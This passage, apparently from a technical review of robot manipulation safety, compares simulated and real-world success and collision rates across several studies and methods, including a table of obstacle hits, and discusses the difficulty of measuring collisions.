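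The agreement between simulated and real results also depends on the task. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation between one policy's simulated and real success was 0.96 across general tasks, but it fell to 0.74 when the developers included three tasks that need precision. The policy put glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real attempts and never in simulation. Hickok also describes a study that compared SIMPLER, an earlier simulator for robot evaluation, with new real trials and found only weak agreement on the ranking of policies. A simulator that predicts well for one robot and set of tasks may therefore predict poorly for another.

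X2Real's policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones, but the gripper moved differently in the two settings. This difference in motion hardly affects a success rate, but it matters for collisions because a gripper that travels higher in one setting may clear an obstacle that it would hit in the other.

None of these studies compares collision rates. The closest matched comparison is the ManiGuard test by Peng and colleagues, in which simulated and real results correlated at 0.91 for success but only 0.09 for rule violations. The correlation for safe success was 0.88, which could easily give false confidence in the safety results. A robot has to complete the task to score a safe success, so this measure can follow task success closely even if the simulation is useless for predicting real violations.

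The correlation of 0.09 is uncertain because it comes from only 12 pairs of results. If the pairs were independent, the true value could lie between about −0.5 and 0.6. Each rate is also based on only 30 episodes, so chance would make any real correlation look weaker. The study gives no reason to rely on simulated violation rates, though it doesn't prove that they are useless.

*SafeDojo* includes collisions, but its comparison is less direct. It tested the same seven methods on SafeLIBERO and on real Franka arms, with 50 real trials each. The tasks were similar but not identical, and the policies had additional training on real demonstrations. The table shows the share of successes in which the robot hit the obstacle.

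| Method | Simulation, Level I | Simulation, Level II | Real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | 12% | 8% | 11% (1 of 9) |
| SafeVLA | 17% | 12% | 10% (2 of 20) |
| SafeDojo | 17% | 13% | 8% (3 of 38) |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 25% | 17% | 50% (5 of 10) |
| PPO | 26% | 17% | 61% (11 of 18) |
| WMPO | 26% | 17% | 65% (17 of 26) |
| WoVR | 26% | 12% | 67% (22 of 33) |

AEGIS, SafeVLA and SafeDojo each include a filter or a training penalty for collisions. On the real robots, 9% of their successes were unsafe, compared with 63% for the other four methods. The simulation separates the same two groups at Level I, but it greatly understates how often the other four hit the obstacle. At Level II, WoVR looks as safe as SafeDojo in simulation, although it had the highest share of unsafe successes on the real robots. The real scenes had a box directly in the robot's path, which may partly explain the higher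 rates there.

A proper test would rebuild some SafeLIBERO scenes on a real table and compare collision rates scene by scene. One obstacle is measurement, because SafeLIBERO's collision test depends on the movement of other objects, with a threshold of 1 millimeter. Fan and colleagues reviewed the nine signals that their safety rules need and found that this one requires external tracking, such as motion capture or several cameras. A robot could obtain the other eight from its own sensors or ones that researchers commonly add, in most cases after calibration.
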